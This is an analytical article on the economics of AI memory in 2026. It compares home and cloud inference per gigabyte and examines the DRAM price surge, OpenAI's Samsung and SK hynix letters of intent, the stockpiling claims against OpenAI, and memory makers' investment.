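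But the comparison assumes that the H100 serves only one user. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so after loading the model it has room for 21 conversations with 2 gigabytes of cache each. To generate one token for each user, it has to read all 80 gigabytes, which it can do about 42 times a second. It would therefore produce roughly 880 tokens a second across the 21 users, about 84 times the Apple chip's output. This is an upper limit because it assumes that only memory slows the H100 down. Even at half that rate, the H100 would produce about twice as many tokens per dollar as the Apple machine and about as many per watt.

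Each user also gets an answer about four times sooner than at home, which frees the memory for someone else. When other people are waiting, counting how many users fit in memory at once therefore understates what HBM can do. For an operator with half its memory empty, the speed improves the service but doesn't save much memory.

People who move to the cloud usually get a bigger model, though, which reduces the saving. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights. With 100 users and 2 gigabytes of cache each, the server needs 12 gigabytes per person, and in HBM that takes more wafer area than the 32 gigabytes of DDR5 in the home PC. With 1,000 users, it needs only 3 gigabytes per person, which takes much less wafer area than the PC's memory. A company as popular as OpenAI easily has enough users to fill such a server, but a hospital that runs a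 private copy for its own staff may not.

The hospital's users would still get much better answers than a 30-billion-parameter model could give them, and they couldn't run the larger model at home. Whether the cloud does more work per gigabyte then depends on how much better those answers are, which the arithmetic doesn't measure.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers have rarely measured directly how much AI work homes and data centers do per gigabyte of memory. They have measured energy instead, which is a useful substitute because batching saves energy and memory for much the same reason, though the size of the savings can differ.

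*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models on an Apple M4 Max and on data-center hardware. When each machine handled one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 got 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the M4 Max. When the B200 handled 64 questions at once, its energy use per question fell by a factor of 12 to 20. For one model with 8 billion parameters, it fell from 6,449 joules to 548.

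For that model, the two advantages multiply to about 27. The figure covers only the AI processors' electricity, not cooling or the rest of the server. Even so, the cloud has a large advantage when it runs the same model with full batches.

The gap is smaller for phones. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) compared an iPhone 14 and a Pixel 8 with a server, using models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. On average, the phones used three times as much energy per token as the server did when it handled 100 prompts together. When the server took prompts one at a time, its energy per token rose 5.4-fold and exceeded that of the phones, so a lightly used server can be less efficient than a phone.

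Batching also helps less as answers get longer. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) separates the fixed energy used by a request from the energy used by each further token. Larger batches spread the fixed part over more users, but the growing cache can make later tokens in very long answers use more energy.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day of 80.2 million questions. A system that sent the easier ones to small models on local machines and the rest to a large cloud model used 64% less energy than sending them all to the large model, even though it chose the right model only 80% of the time. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, as the researchers point out, which weakens the result as an argument for AI at home. A cloud company could run the same small models on its own servers, in batches, and would probably save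 even more.

### What a home computer can run in late 2026

Open models that fit on a good home computer are now useful for serious work. On 20 November 2026, Thinking Machines, an AI lab founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model for laptops. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that it scored 48.2% on DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, ahead of every other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Constantin's *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026) reports that the model built a flight simulator on a laptop during a flight.

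Google's Gemma 4 12B, a model for cheaper machines, needs a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model*. MentorCruise's *Local LLMs 2 years later* cites a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B produced 112 tokens a second on an Apple M5, nearly twice as fast as with the previous version of the software. *Edge0-145B, el software que mueve 145.000 millones en un portátil* (Maldonado, 2026) describes a model with 145 billion parameters that runs on a laptop at 80 tokens a second.

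| Model | Parameters | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | Computer with 16 GB |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 13 GB for half-byte weights (calculated) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | Computer with 32 GB or more |
| Edge0-145B | 145 billion | 29 GB at peak |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | At least 180 GB |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 297 GB for half-byte weights (calculated) |

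Edge0-145B's peak of 29 gigabytes is surprisingly low, because its weights alone would take 72.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. To stay within 29 gigabytes, the software must either round the weights much more heavily, which usually makes answers worse, or leave most of them on the drive until they are needed.

Many of these models run at a decent speed because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. On a desktop with ordinary DDR5 that delivers 90 gigabytes a second, a 30-gigabyte model that uses all its weights for every token can produce at most three tokens a second. If it uses only a tenth of them, the limit rises to 30, which is faster than most people read. This matters to Altman's argument because it makes the ordinary RAM in home computers much more useful for AI than it was a few years ago.

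Rounding a model's weights helps too. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model with half-byte weights scored 49% on a set of graduate-level questions, while a 4-billion-parameter model with two-byte weights scored 48.5%. The larger model's weights also take less memory, 7 gigabytes instead of 8. An owner with limited RAM is usually better off with a bigger model that has been heavily rounded.

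The same study found that local models could handle 88.7% of single chat and reasoning questions. That figure is generous because it counts a question as handled if any of more than 20 local models got it right, and a person at home wouldn't know in advance which one to ask. The best single model handled 71%, and its 120 billion parameters need far more memory than most PCs have. The study tested models from 2025. Local models have improved since then, but people now expect AI to do longer jobs than answering single questions.

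Cloud models still score higher on a broad index of AI ability. Inkling 2 Mini scores 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), while GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scores 28. GPT-6 Luna also costs less, at 15 cents per test task compared with 59 cents for Inkling 2 Mini when Thinking Machines runs it in the cloud. Inkling 2 Mini produces about 152,000 tokens for an average task, which would take 25 minutes on a home computer at 100 tokens a second.

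A better open model needs much more memory. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model, which has 23 times as many parameters as Inkling 2 Mini, scores 31 on the same index. Its predecessor, Inkling-Small, already needed at least 180 gigabytes with half-byte weights and 600 with two-byte weights, according to vLLM's guide *Inkling Small*. If many people tried to run models of that size at home, Altman's complaint would be hard to answer.

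People who like local AI mostly seem to use it alongside the cloud. Sagrista, in *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, describes running Alibaba's models on a gaming laptop with 32 gigabytes of RAM and another 16 on the graphics card, and using a remote service for some other work. Ollama, the program Salomons uses for his local models, now also has a cloud service for open models too big for its users' machines. The choice Altman described between memory at home and memory in a data center is therefore less stark in practice.

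### Memory that people need anyway

The comparison of 32 gigabytes at home with 2.3 in the cloud treats the home memory as if people bought it only for AI. But a PC needs RAM for its browser and games wherever the AI runs, so the comparison should count only the extra memory someone buys to run a model, which is none if the model fits in a PC they already own.

A person who chooses a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 16 buys 16 extra gigabytes. In the example that includes ordinary DRAM, the cloud needs the equivalent of 13 gigabytes for each active user, so it saves very little memory if everyone is active at once. If eight in twenty owners are active at the busiest time, the cloud needs about 5 gigabytes per owner, roughly a third of the extra memory each owner would buy.

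Guégain and Coignion made a related choice when they attributed 88–90% of the carbon emissions from AI on phones to making the phone. They assumed that running models wears out the battery and that people then replace the whole phone. That is reasonable for a heavy user. But if the owner was going to buy a new phone after three years anyway, running a model on the old one adds little beyond the emissions from electricity. RAM hardly wears out with use, so the case for ignoring the emissions from making memory that somebody already owns is even stronger.

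## The 2026 rise in memory prices and OpenAI's part in it

BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026), a shopping guide that earns commissions on sales, listed a 16-gigabyte DDR5 kit at $247.99 and a 32-gigabyte kit at $487.99 on 19 November. A year earlier, a 32-gigabyte kit cost about $129. PC owners had spent much of that year reading that AI companies were buying up the world's memory, so they were unlikely to welcome the remark by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the best-known of those companies, that the memory in their homes was in the wrong place.

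Altman's remark also came at a bad time, on Thursday 29 October. The next day, shares in Intel, the biggest maker of PC processors, fell by almost 30% after it forecast weak PC sales. Altman landed in South Korea that night, local time. Jie (2026) reports in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* that on Saturday he met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with the chair of SK Group, which controls SK hynix. Jie writes that Altman arrived with two problems: getting enough memory chips and raising the money for the data centers to put them in.

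### Contract, spot and shop prices

Large customers such as cloud companies and PC brands buy memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with the makers, usually every quarter. Traders and smaller firms buy chips for immediate delivery at spot prices, which can change daily.

TrendForce estimates that contract prices for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, rose by 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026 (GMT8 Press, *TrendForce*). It forecast further rises of 58–63% in the second quarter (Tom's Hardware, *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*), 13–18% in the third (DRAMeXchange, *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026) and 10–15% in the fourth (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026).

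| Quarter of 2026 | Rise in contract price | Price of a chip that cost $10 at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93–98% | $20 |
| Second | 58–63% (forecast) | $31 |
| Third | 13–18% (forecast) | $36 |
| Fourth | 10–15% (forecast) | $41 |

The last column uses the middle of each range. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) cites higher estimates, with price increases of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, which would take the $10 chip to $59. The industry's revenue grew by 59.5% in the second quarter and 24.5% in the third, which fits TrendForce's forecasts better than these higher estimates.

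Counterpoint's figures point to a similar rise. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. With revenue at 4.69 times its earlier level and shipments at 1.04 times, the average price was about 4.5 times as high.

Spot prices moved earlier. Contrary Research found that DDR5 spot prices rose 600%, or sevenfold, in the six months to February 2026. Trading then cooled. In June, buyers were refusing to pay the higher prices sellers quoted, according to Read's *Memory Spot Price Update*. By late July, spot prices for DDR5 modules were at record highs again, Han (2026) reported in *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*.

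The shop prices here come from two sources. The 2025 figures are from Tom, who runs the hardware-leaks channel Moore's Law Is Dead and has no connection to Tom's Hardware. In *Sam Altman's Dirty DRAM Deal*, he says he ordered a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit in early November and found it selling for $330 three weeks later, an increase of 156%. The 2026 figures are BottleneckPC's prices for cheap 32-gigabyte kits of a common speed.

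| Date | 32 GB DDR5 kit |
|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | $129 (calculated) |
| Late November 2025 | $330 |
| September 2026 | About $395 |
| 10 November 2026 | About $485 |
| 19 November 2026 | $487.99 |

These prices aren't all for the same kit, so the series is rough. Still, more than half of the year's rise seems to have happened in three weeks of November 2025, before most of the rise in contract prices. Shops reacted to the shortage first, and big buyers' contract prices caught up over the following year. Kit prices dipped in the United States and China in March 2026, according to TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*.

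A survey of shops in Tokyo's electronics district in early November 2026 found only one kit of two 16-gigabyte modules for less than 60,000 yen, according to 佐藤 (2026), in *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に*. A pair of 64-gigabyte modules cost 550,000 yen, more than twice as much per gigabyte as that kit, so buyers who wanted enough memory for a large model paid a higher rate.

Buying older memory wasn't an obvious way to avoid high prices. Rojas (2026) reports in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that the price of this DRAM chip had set a record for the nineteenth month in a row. The chip was probably the one-gigabyte version of the previous standard, DDR4, which Sozinov put at $25 around the start of September in *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago*. But the chip price is a poor guide to what shoppers pay, since BottleneckPC found 16 gigabytes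 of DDR4 for $129.99, or about $8 a gigabyte.

### What happened to PCs, phones and consoles

Research firms estimated that PC shipments fell by between 21% and 22.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026). According to TrendForce figures relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026), notebook shipments fell 14% in the third quarter and were expected to fall another 9% in the fourth. Together, those drops would leave notebook shipments 22% below their spring level. PC memory prices were meanwhile rising 13–18% in the fourth quarter.

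PC brands kept buying memory because they expected it to be even harder to get in 2027, according to 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, although a part normally gets cheaper when fewer people want the product it goes into. 蘇 also reports that a growing share of the notebooks in stock would contain expensive memory, which would hurt sales. A rise in chip prices therefore affects laptop buyers some months later.

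Phones followed a similar course. The price of an older type of phone memory was expected to rise by at least 70–75% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). Phone shipments had already fallen 4.1% in the first quarter, to 289.7 million, about 12 million fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in I-Connect007's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). Samsung and Apple sold more phones, so the decline came entirely from smaller brands.

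The evidence is thinner for consoles. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles use GDDR6, a type of DRAM made for graphics, and 蘇 reports that suppliers were cutting its production and gradually leaving the market. The leaker Tom predicted in late 2025 that Xbox prices might rise and that Sony would hold out longer because it had stocked up over the summer. By December 2025, a 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost more than a games console, according to Contrary Research.

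That month Micron announced that it would wind down Crucial, its brand of memory and drives for people who build or upgrade their own computers. It said it wanted to "improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments", meaning data centers. Micron still sells memory to PC and phone makers, but it gave up selling directly to the kind of person who later mocked Altman. Those buyers can still get modules from other brands, which have to buy their chips from Micron or its rivals.

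### Intel's worst day in 52 years

The reported fall in Intel's shares is accurate. TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026) reports the drop, and *Intel sufre la mayor caída en Bolsa de su historia* (Millán and Belinchón, 2026) puts the loss at about $130 billion of market value. Reports of a 20% fall, such as *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance* (Wheatley, 2026), describe the evening before, when the shares began dropping in after-hours trading.

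Intel's revenue rose 21% in the past quarter, and its data-center business grew by nearly 80% to $7.3 billion. But Intel forecast revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion for the December quarter, below the $17.1 billion analysts had expected, according to MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026). Intel blamed a weak PC market, which MarketWatch attributed to memory prices and to companies having less money for laptops. Intel's finance chief expected the slowdown to last through at least the first half of 2027, which helps explain why shareholders lost much more than the shortfall of about $1.6 billion.

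Memory prices can't explain all of the fall in Intel's share price in October. The shares lost 45% over the month, according to *Intel Is Down 45% in October, Its Worst Month Ever* (Ehsan, 2026). If they lost 30% on the last trading day, they had already fallen about 21% before it.

### What OpenAI signed in Seoul

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI, Samsung and SK announced the agreements that critics had in mind, under which the two Korean groups would join Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Samsung and SK hynix planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer start is a wafer entering the production line, so the number describes factory capacity. OpenAI gave no price or delivery date and didn't mention an order.

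OpenAI's statement gave 900,000 wafers a month as a production goal, while SK Group (2025) described it as the most OpenAI might want, and neither described it as a purchase. SK hynix had signed a letter of intent to supply HBM and would set up production that could meet demand of up to 900,000 wafers a month, more than double the whole industry's HBM capacity. The companies would settle the actual volumes in later talks. Sixteen:Nine's *OpenAI and Samsung Sign Agreement to Build Global AI Infrastructure* (2025) reports that Samsung planned to meet part of the demand alongside SK hynix.

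The claim that 900,000 wafers a month was 40% of the world's DRAM came from the press. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* credits it to Tom's Hardware, which cited Reuters, and presents 40% as a possible maximum. The percentage is correct for 2025, when the industry could process roughly 2.25 million wafers a month. But the two suppliers, Samsung and SK hynix, couldn't have delivered anything close to 900,000. DIGITIMES put Samsung's entire DRAM capacity at 600,000 to 650,000 wafers a month. Contrary Research's figures for February 2026 were about 680,000 for Samsung and 620,000 for SK hynix, so OpenAI's 900,000 would have taken 69% of their combined capacity.

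Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, said OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers "in 2029", according to Contrary Research. Most coverage left out the date. Taken literally, his statement could mean 900,000 for the whole year, or 75,000 a month, about 3% of 2025 output. Since the companies all said "per month", he probably left those words out. But if 2029 is right, the 40% figure is 2029 demand as a share of 2025 supply. If the industry were making 3 million wafers a month by then, OpenAI's share would be 30%.

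There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how much memory OpenAI has received under the letters. *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI* (Shaik, 2026) reports that the two companies widened their work in September 2026 to custom AI chips and next-generation memory. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*, Altman's trip after the podcast produced no new memory deal. Samsung called the trip a seminar on AI for executives. Thirteen months after the signing, Jie still described the 900,000 wafers as a production target and "not a binding order".

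Memory had become much harder to get by then, which gave a buyer with only a letter of intent a reason to visit suppliers. Samsung said it had sold all its HBM for 2027. SK hynix said customers had effectively reserved its production through 2029, though Jie notes that this included volumes still under negotiation.

### Letters, contracts and warehouses

A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree on. It usually leaves both free to withdraw, although it can contain binding clauses on matters such as secrecy. A supply contract obliges the maker to deliver and the customer to pay. Stock, the only one of the three that can be kept in a warehouse, is memory that a buyer has received but not yet installed.

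Other buyers have reportedly discussed firmer commitments. Microsoft and Google were negotiating three-year agreements with SK hynix that included minimum prices and 10–30% payment up front, according to GMT8 Press' *Giants Rush To Secure DRAM*. Microsoft's advance payment to Samsung, under a separate deal, might exceed $10 billion. A minimum price protects the maker if the market collapses, and an advance gives it cash before it has made the chips. OpenAI, Samsung and SK announced no such terms.

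Many writers treated the letters as contracts. *RAMageddon* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, starts its account of the shortage with the Seoul announcement and says that OpenAI expected to "secure and purchase" the 900,000 wafers. Contrary Research writes that OpenAI "has contracted" them. Readers of such accounts would have taken Altman's remark as a complaint from the person who had caused the shortage.

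Tom's Hardware encouraged that reading. Its standfirst was "With data centers full of RAM, your PC is apparently the problem", and its first sentence contrasted Altman's data centers with a reader's 32 gigabytes. Moon's headline for Engadget included the accusation that PC owners were hoarding memory. The summary underneath mentioned the world's limited supply of DRAM but not who was buying most of it. Windows Central blamed the AI companies outright. The three outlets differed on who was using too much memory, and Tom's Hardware came closest to what angry PC owners thought. Its account was also a little unfair, because Altman's point had been about how often people use memory, and a data center can have a lot of memory and still use it more.

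### Did AI demand push prices up?

Demand for servers is the likeliest cause of the rise, since PC and phone makers were selling fewer machines and, if Counterpoint is right, memory makers' combined shipments grew by 4%. A single AI server needs roughly eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional one, according to Fortune (2026), and cloud companies were buying many of them.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the biggest cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with DRAM and flash together making up 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 for memory and $48 for the rest. Memory would therefore account for all of the growth in 2027, while spending on buildings, processors and networks would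 fall slightly. Part of this shift reflects higher memory prices, but the forecast still shows that the cloud companies were willing to keep paying them.

In its outlook for the second quarter of 2026, DRAMeXchange wrote that cloud companies' readiness to accept price increases had led other customers to accept them too, to avoid losing their supply. A laptop maker has much less room to accept increases than a cloud company, because it has to sell the laptops it makes.

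AI was one of several causes. Tom and Contrary Research both report that buyers let their reserves run down in the summer of 2025 because American tariffs kept changing. Tom adds that memory was getting cheaper, so buyers saw no reason to hurry. Both also report that Korean makers had stopped selling old equipment to budget manufacturers for fear of American retaliation, leaving it idle. By early December, inventories covered only three weeks of demand, down from nine and a half in July. Memory makers were also slow to build new plants.

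Thin reserves matter because buyers find it hard to do without memory. A PC maker can put 8 gigabytes in a laptop instead of 16, but it can't leave the memory out. Economists measure this with elasticity, which here is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If it stays constant:

price now ÷ old price = (amount wanted at the old price ÷ amount available)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

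If customers at the old price would have wanted 30% more memory than the year before, and makers supplied 4% more, demand at that price would be 1.25 times supply. With a price elasticity of 0.15, the price would have to rise to 1.25^6.7, or about 4.4 times its old level, to bring demand down to supply. The 30% and the 0.15 are invented, and chosen to give something like the actual rise. This example shows how a shortage of a fifth can more than quadruple the price, even if nobody has bought up most of the supply.

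The claim that AI demand drove the rise is right, but the same demand would have raised prices less in a year when warehouses were full. The claim is about AI demand in general, not any one company's.

### Was it OpenAI in particular?

Some memory prices rose before the Seoul deals, which makes it harder to blame the deals for the increase. Micron and the flash maker Sandisk raised their prices in September 2025, according to Contrary Research, before OpenAI announced the deals. The run of monthly records that Rojas describes would have started in April 2025, six months before the letters. Those records are weaker evidence than they seem, because makers were already phasing out DDR4 and its price could have risen without AI.

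Tom's explanation works even if OpenAI never received a wafer. He says the market had no spare supply left when OpenAI surprised everyone with two huge deals on the same day, which made its rivals and the PC brands rush to buy whatever they could. A purchasing manager who reads that 40% of next year's supply may be gone will order early, and if enough managers do so, the price goes up.

Some of this is plausible. SK hynix shares jumped 12% after the announcement, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips* (2025), so it was news to investors. The steepest rise in shop prices came within two months. But Tom relies on unnamed people in the trade for his evidence that the deals caused a panic, and he offers no way to separate the deals' effect from that of other events that autumn. Contrary Research reports that the cloud companies were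 settling their 2026 data-center budgets at the time, and they would have needed the memory whatever OpenAI did.

If a customer who wants 5% of the previous year's supply left the market, demand would grow by 25% instead of 30%, and the formula gives a 3.4-fold price rise instead of a 4.4-fold one. In a market this tight, a single large customer can therefore raise the price for everyone by almost a third. OpenAI may well have had an effect of that kind, but so would any other customer of the same size, and there were several.

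The best public evidence on those customers is what they have agreed or are negotiating with suppliers. In July 2026 the Korean government announced deals worth $950 billion, according to Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (2026). SK hynix was to supply $750 billion of memory over five years to companies including Nvidia, and the other $200 billion covered Samsung's work for the chip designer Broadcom. NVIDIA (2026) put its own partnership with SK at more than $500 billion, including the construction of data centers. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Report a Surge in Chip Requests* gives their legal form, which is no firmer than OpenAI's. Wccftech relays a Korean report that Microsoft was close to a three-year DDR5 contract worth tens of trillions of won. (Ten trillion won is about $7 billion.)

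| Buyer | Supplier | Size | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Samsung, SK hynix | Up to 900,000 wafers a month | Letters of intent |
| Nvidia | SK Group | Over $500 billion, including data centers | Letters of intent |
| Broadcom | Samsung | Over $200 billion in five years, including chip manufacturing | Memorandum of understanding |
| Microsoft | SK hynix | Tens of trillions of won over three years | Final negotiations |
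| Microsoft, Google | Samsung | Three to five years | In discussion |

OpenAI's entry looks by far the largest in dollars. The industry took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 40% of that is $77 billion, or about $308 billion a year. The $950 billion of July deals comes to $190 billion a year. OpenAI was trying to raise money for its data centers when Altman went to Korea, and it could not afford to spend $308 billion a year on memory. This is a good reason not to treat the 900,000 wafers as what OpenAI buys now.

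OpenAI's share is hard to work out, even in principle, because much of its memory arrives inside other companies' products. When Nvidia buys HBM for a processor that ends up running ChatGPT, the purchase counts as Nvidia's. OpenAI is also developing its own AI chips with Broadcom, so some of Broadcom's $200 billion may be OpenAI's demand. OpenAI is certainly one of the companies whose growth made memory scarce. Nobody outside the industry can say that it was the main one, and judging by the cloud companies' budgets, prices would probably have soared without it.

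### The stockpiling claim

The most serious charge, which Tom made in late 2025, is that OpenAI buys memory it doesn't need so that others can't have it. He wrote that the Korean deals were for raw, uncut wafers that nobody had assigned to any type of memory, and that the wafers seemed likely to end up in warehouses. He took this as a sign that one main purpose of the deals was to keep memory from OpenAI's rivals.

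SK hynix's statement contradicts the claim about raw wafers. The company agreed to supply HBM, a finished product, and its figure of "900,000 DRAM wafers per month" measures the production needed to make it. Memory makers routinely express capacity this way. Tom seems to have mistaken a unit of measurement for the product being sold. He qualifies the stockpiling claim with "seems", but other people often dropped that word when they repeated the story.

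In February 2026, Contrary Research suggested that OpenAI might be cornering the memory market to stop people from running AI on their own devices. It calculated that Stargate's 10 gigawatts of data centers would need about 3 million wafers in total, less than 30% of the 10.8 million that OpenAI would get in a year at 900,000 a month.

The calculation contains an arithmetic error. It assumes 3 million boards of Nvidia processors, each with half a wafer's worth of memory. That makes 1.5 million wafers, so by its own figures OpenAI would need only 14% of the 10.8 million. The conclusion would still be wrong after this correction, because the 10.8 million was never an order. The calculation also compares a yearly rate of supply, which the suppliers might reach around 2029, with the needs of a single set of data centers. OpenAI would presumably keep building after the first 10 gigawatts, and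 it needs ordinary servers as well as AI ones. Nvidia's newest boards have roughly twice as much memory, measured by wafer area, as those in the calculation, but they also draw more power, so a gigawatt can power fewer of them.

The motive is coherent, since OpenAI has something to lose if people run good models at home, but the plan would be extremely expensive. Keeping even a tenth of the world's DRAM off the market would cost about $19 billion a quarter at late-2026 prices, and each purchase would raise the price of the next. OpenAI would be making its own data centers more expensive to inconvenience people, most of whom can't run models as good as its best at home. Most of its serious competitors are in the cloud and have their own memory contracts.

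Tom also claimed, according to Notebookcheck, that OpenAI employees had been visiting shops to buy DDR5 kits. If any did, the memory would have been for desktop machines, because such kits don't work in servers. A few purchases like these wouldn't affect the world price of memory.

The accusation requires that OpenAI has surplus memory and intends to deprive others of it, and so far there is no good evidence of either. A surplus can't be ruled out, because companies that fear a shortage commonly order more than they need, and OpenAI doesn't publish how much memory it holds.

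The evidence of unused memory is better for other companies. American cloud firms' DRAM stocks built up in the second quarter of 2026, according to a July report from DRAMeXchange, because the firms couldn't get enough ordinary processors to finish their servers. They kept buying anyway because they expected server memory to be short in 2027. Such stockpiling is common and sensible for each firm, but it left some of the world's scarce DRAM in storage while PC owners were paying record prices. By Altman's standard, that is worse than putting the memory in a gaming PC, where it would at least be used in the evening.

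## Why memory makers have not simply made more

Altman and most of his critics agree that the world should make more memory. Memory makers can afford to do so. SK hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, 80% of its revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung earned 107.4 trillion won, nearly all of it from chips (Xinhua, 2026, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*).

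Under Adam Smith's idea of the invisible hand, high profits lead companies to produce more until prices fall. Altman thinks this isn't working in the memory market, because the makers' investment lags so far behind their profits.

### The memory cycle

A memory plant takes two to four years to build and equip, so a maker must decide whether to build without knowing what memory will cost when the plant opens. When prices are high, all the makers tend to expand at once, their plants open at about the same time, and prices collapse. Most of a plant's cost has already been spent by then, so its owner usually loses less by running it than by closing it, and the glut continues. Makers stop building, demand catches up after a few years, and the next shortage begins.

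Prices fall as steeply in a glut as they rise in a shortage. At the price elasticity of 0.15 used earlier, a modest shortage could quadruple prices, and a 10% surplus would cut them by 47%.

The last bust came in 2023, after people had bought all the PCs they needed during the pandemic. Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won that year, SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won, and Micron lost $5.7 billion in its 2023 fiscal year, for a total of about $23 billion. SK hynix cut its investment by more than half. Samsung halted work on its P5 plant in Pyeongtaek and resumed it only in November 2025, with production due in 2028. Had Samsung kept building, P5 might be making chips during the present shortage.

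Altman said memory makers "almost went bankrupt" from building too much. Some did become insolvent, including Qimonda of Germany in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012.

### Where the profits went

The table compares operating profit with capital spending. The figures include flash memory, and Samsung's include its other businesses.

| Maker and period | Operating profit | Capital spending | Spending as a share of profit |
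|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, fiscal 2025 | $9.8 billion | $13.8 billion | 141% |
| Micron, fiscal 2026 | $99.3 billion | $27.4 billion | 28% |
| SK hynix, 2025 | 47.2 trillion won | 30.2 trillion won | 64% |
| SK hynix, January–September 2026 | More than 143 trillion won | 31.2 trillion won | Less than 22% |
| Samsung, January–September 2026 | 254.2 trillion won | 56.9 trillion won | 22% |

Micron's profits come from 박 (2026), *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, and its 2025 spending comes from Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth*. Its 2026 spending is operating cash flow minus free cash flow, both as reported by 凤凰网. SK hynix's spending comes from 이 (2026), *SK하이닉스 설비투자 올해 3분기까지 31조원…사상 최대 규모*, and Samsung's figures come from 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*.

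Altman's figures hold up fairly well. To illustrate the industry's earlier bad years, he described a company investing $20 billion to make $19 billion, and Micron did worse than that as recently as fiscal 2025. He also said that each of these companies would make about $100 billion of free cash flow in a year. Micron made $62.3 billion in fiscal 2026, but $33.2 billion of that came in the last quarter, a pace of more than $130 billion a year.

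Investment has also lagged behind profit, as he says, but this is weak evidence of a failing market because profits can jump within a few months, and building a plant takes longer. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270% above its 2025 average. An increase like that would shrink investment as a share of profit even if every maker were building as fast as possible.

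Memory makers are investing more. Micron's investment doubled in a year, and SK hynix spent more in nine months than in the whole of 2025. Micron expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, which would nearly double its spending again (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*). High profits are leading to new plants, as they should, but slowly.

The makers' use of the rest of the money is better evidence for Altman. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than three times what it invested in the first nine months and enough to pay for roughly five plants like M15X, its newest, which it priced at over 20 trillion won in 2024. It still had 98.7 trillion won in cash net of debt, according to 杨 (2026) in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. Samsung declared a 30 trillion won dividend for the third quarter alone, as 박 (2026) reports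 in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*. Micron says it will return all its excess cash to shareholders over time.

Announced plans are a poor guide to what a company will build. In June 2026 Samsung announced investments of 2,655 trillion won, a figure from a headline listed with 每日经济新闻's *三星电子第三季度净利润75.21万亿韩元，预估89.06万亿韩元* (2026). At this year's pace, Samsung would need 35 years to spend that much.

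### Reasons to build slowly

The makers aren't short of money, so either they can't build much faster or they don't want to.

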